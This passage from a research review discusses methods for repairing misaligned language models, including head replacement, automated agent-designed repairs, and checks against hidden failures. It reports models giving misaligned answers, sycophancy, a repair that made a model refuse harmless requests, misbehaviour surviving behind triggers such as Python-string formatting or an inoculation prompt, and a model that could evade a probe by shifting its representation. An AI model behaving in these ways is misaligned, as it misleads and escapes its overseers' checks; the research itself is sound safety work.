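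For each model, they computed a misaligned direction by subtracting the mean activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. They copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original model's activations in that direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five for all three models. To repair each model, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the same heads' outputs from the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The control is an average over ten sets of random heads from the same layers.

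| Fine-tuned on | No repair | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The repaired models were at least as coherent as before, and their scores on 30 simple maths questions changed by at most one. The three shared heads had partly the same function in each model. Copying their outputs from one model into another recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred.

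This is good evidence that a few heads account for much of the misalignment, at least on the nine prompts in the final test. It doesn't show that a repair requires identifying them. Haseeb and Tahir began their search for the heads by computing a direction, but they didn't report the effect of simply removing it. Removing such a direction eliminated nearly all the misalignment in Soligo and colleagues' model, while replacing heads left between 11% and 23% of answers misaligned in Haseeb and Tahir's tests. The models differ, so these results aren't directly comparable. To show that the extra detail is needed, replacing heads would have to work better than removing the direction in the same model. Replacing heads in this way also requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one.

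### Which repairs automated researchers chose

Most of these studies compare a few methods chosen in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents chose from a much wider range. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, wrote training programs and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes on one graphics processor for each attempt. They worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark data, and methods that significantly reduced general ability were rejected.

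The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Most used ordinary fine-tuning on examples (56%) or training on preferred and rejected answers (28%), and 74% used text the target model had written. Activation steering appeared in 24% of the methods and was especially common for sycophancy. The methods for jailbreaks combined fine-tuning with edits to a refusal direction.

In the winning method for sycophancy, the agents steered a copy of the model away from the sycophantic direction, then trained the original to match the copy's predictions. The finished model needed no steering. This approach is attractive because it turns an intervention on activations into a lasting change in the weights, so a developer can test the result like any other trained model.

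Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search under tighter rules to see what had made the difference. They scored each method by how far it closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, combined over several benchmarks.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on data of any kind | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning on public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on data of any kind, plus matching the predictions of a frozen copy | 18.7% |
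| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement came from matching a frozen copy's predictions, which needs no activations. Chen and colleagues credit steering with much of the rest. That is plausible because 74% of the methods in the unrestricted run used steering, but the last row also allowed several other techniques. Each row also comes from a single search, so chance could account for the final 7.7 points. In a related experiment, repeating the same search changed the result by more than the differences between conditions, which were about six and nearly nine points.

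They also tried a much larger target, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data for it but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found around 2,400 examples that brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. So a repair that didn't use the model's internals brought even a leading model fairly close to the released version's score. However, both scores came from audits with Petri, and Sonnet 5 had been choosing its data by how well the trained model did on those audits.

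### Testing a repair with something other than its target

A developer who optimises a model against a measure tends to get a model that satisfies that measure. The developer needs a different test to find out whether the failure is gone or the model has learned another way to score well.

In a study by Chen and colleagues, agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in GLM-4-32B, an open model. The method with the highest score, 48.0, also made the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers had planned a check for excessive refusal, so they rejected that method. The best method that passed every check scored only 21.6. Of the 73 methods they rejected, 69 failed the refusal check. Without it, the search would have produced a model that looked much safer but was less useful.

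The main experiments tested the methods on one benchmark hidden from the agents, and also with Petri audits that played no part in choosing the method. The best methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

A new benchmark can miss the same failures as the old one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three popular repairs for emergent misalignment: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three performed well on the standard questions. The researchers then changed the prompts to resemble the bad training data.

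Including good data in training can restrict misbehaviour to certain prompts without eliminating it. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format them as a Python string. Another model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly every time, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

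Training on good data afterwards left much less of the failure in place. After 10,000 good examples, the failure rate was close to zero on standard questions and 0.41% with the Python prompt. Wang and colleagues used only about 120 examples in their repair, so it would be worth testing with prompts that look like code.

After inoculation, the most obvious trigger still worked: the inoculation prompt itself. One dataset teaches GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler when a question has a certain format. The researchers inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models did so nearly every time, and some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A second inoculation prompt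 left far fewer triggers, so the outcome depends heavily on the wording. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself reduced the misalignment triggered by the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%.

Dubiński and colleagues didn't test repairs that alter activations. Preventive steering might well have a similar weakness, because the model trains on bad answers while its activations contain the evil vector. A prompt that shifts the activations in the same direction could bring the bad answers back.

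Repairs that target a probe also need a check other than that probe. Suppose the shop trains its assistant until the score along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ is low in every chat. The model could stop planning forbidden refunds, or it could come to represent them along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $u$. Moving an activation any distance in that direction doesn't change its score, so the score would be low in both cases. Soligo and colleagues' adapter caused misalignment while writing almost perpendicular to the misaligned direction, so a behaviour can start in a direction that a given probe doesn't measure. To tell which had happened, the shop would have to count forbidden promises in new chats or train a fresh probe on the repaired model.

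Internal readings can also help check a repair that targeted behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, although the standard test gave a misalignment score of zero. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on a different mixture, also with 5% insecure code, misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings. The latent may therefore have detected a real failure that the standard questions missed. Changing the format of the questions would also have exposed the failure, without an SAE, but only if someone had suspected that the format mattered.
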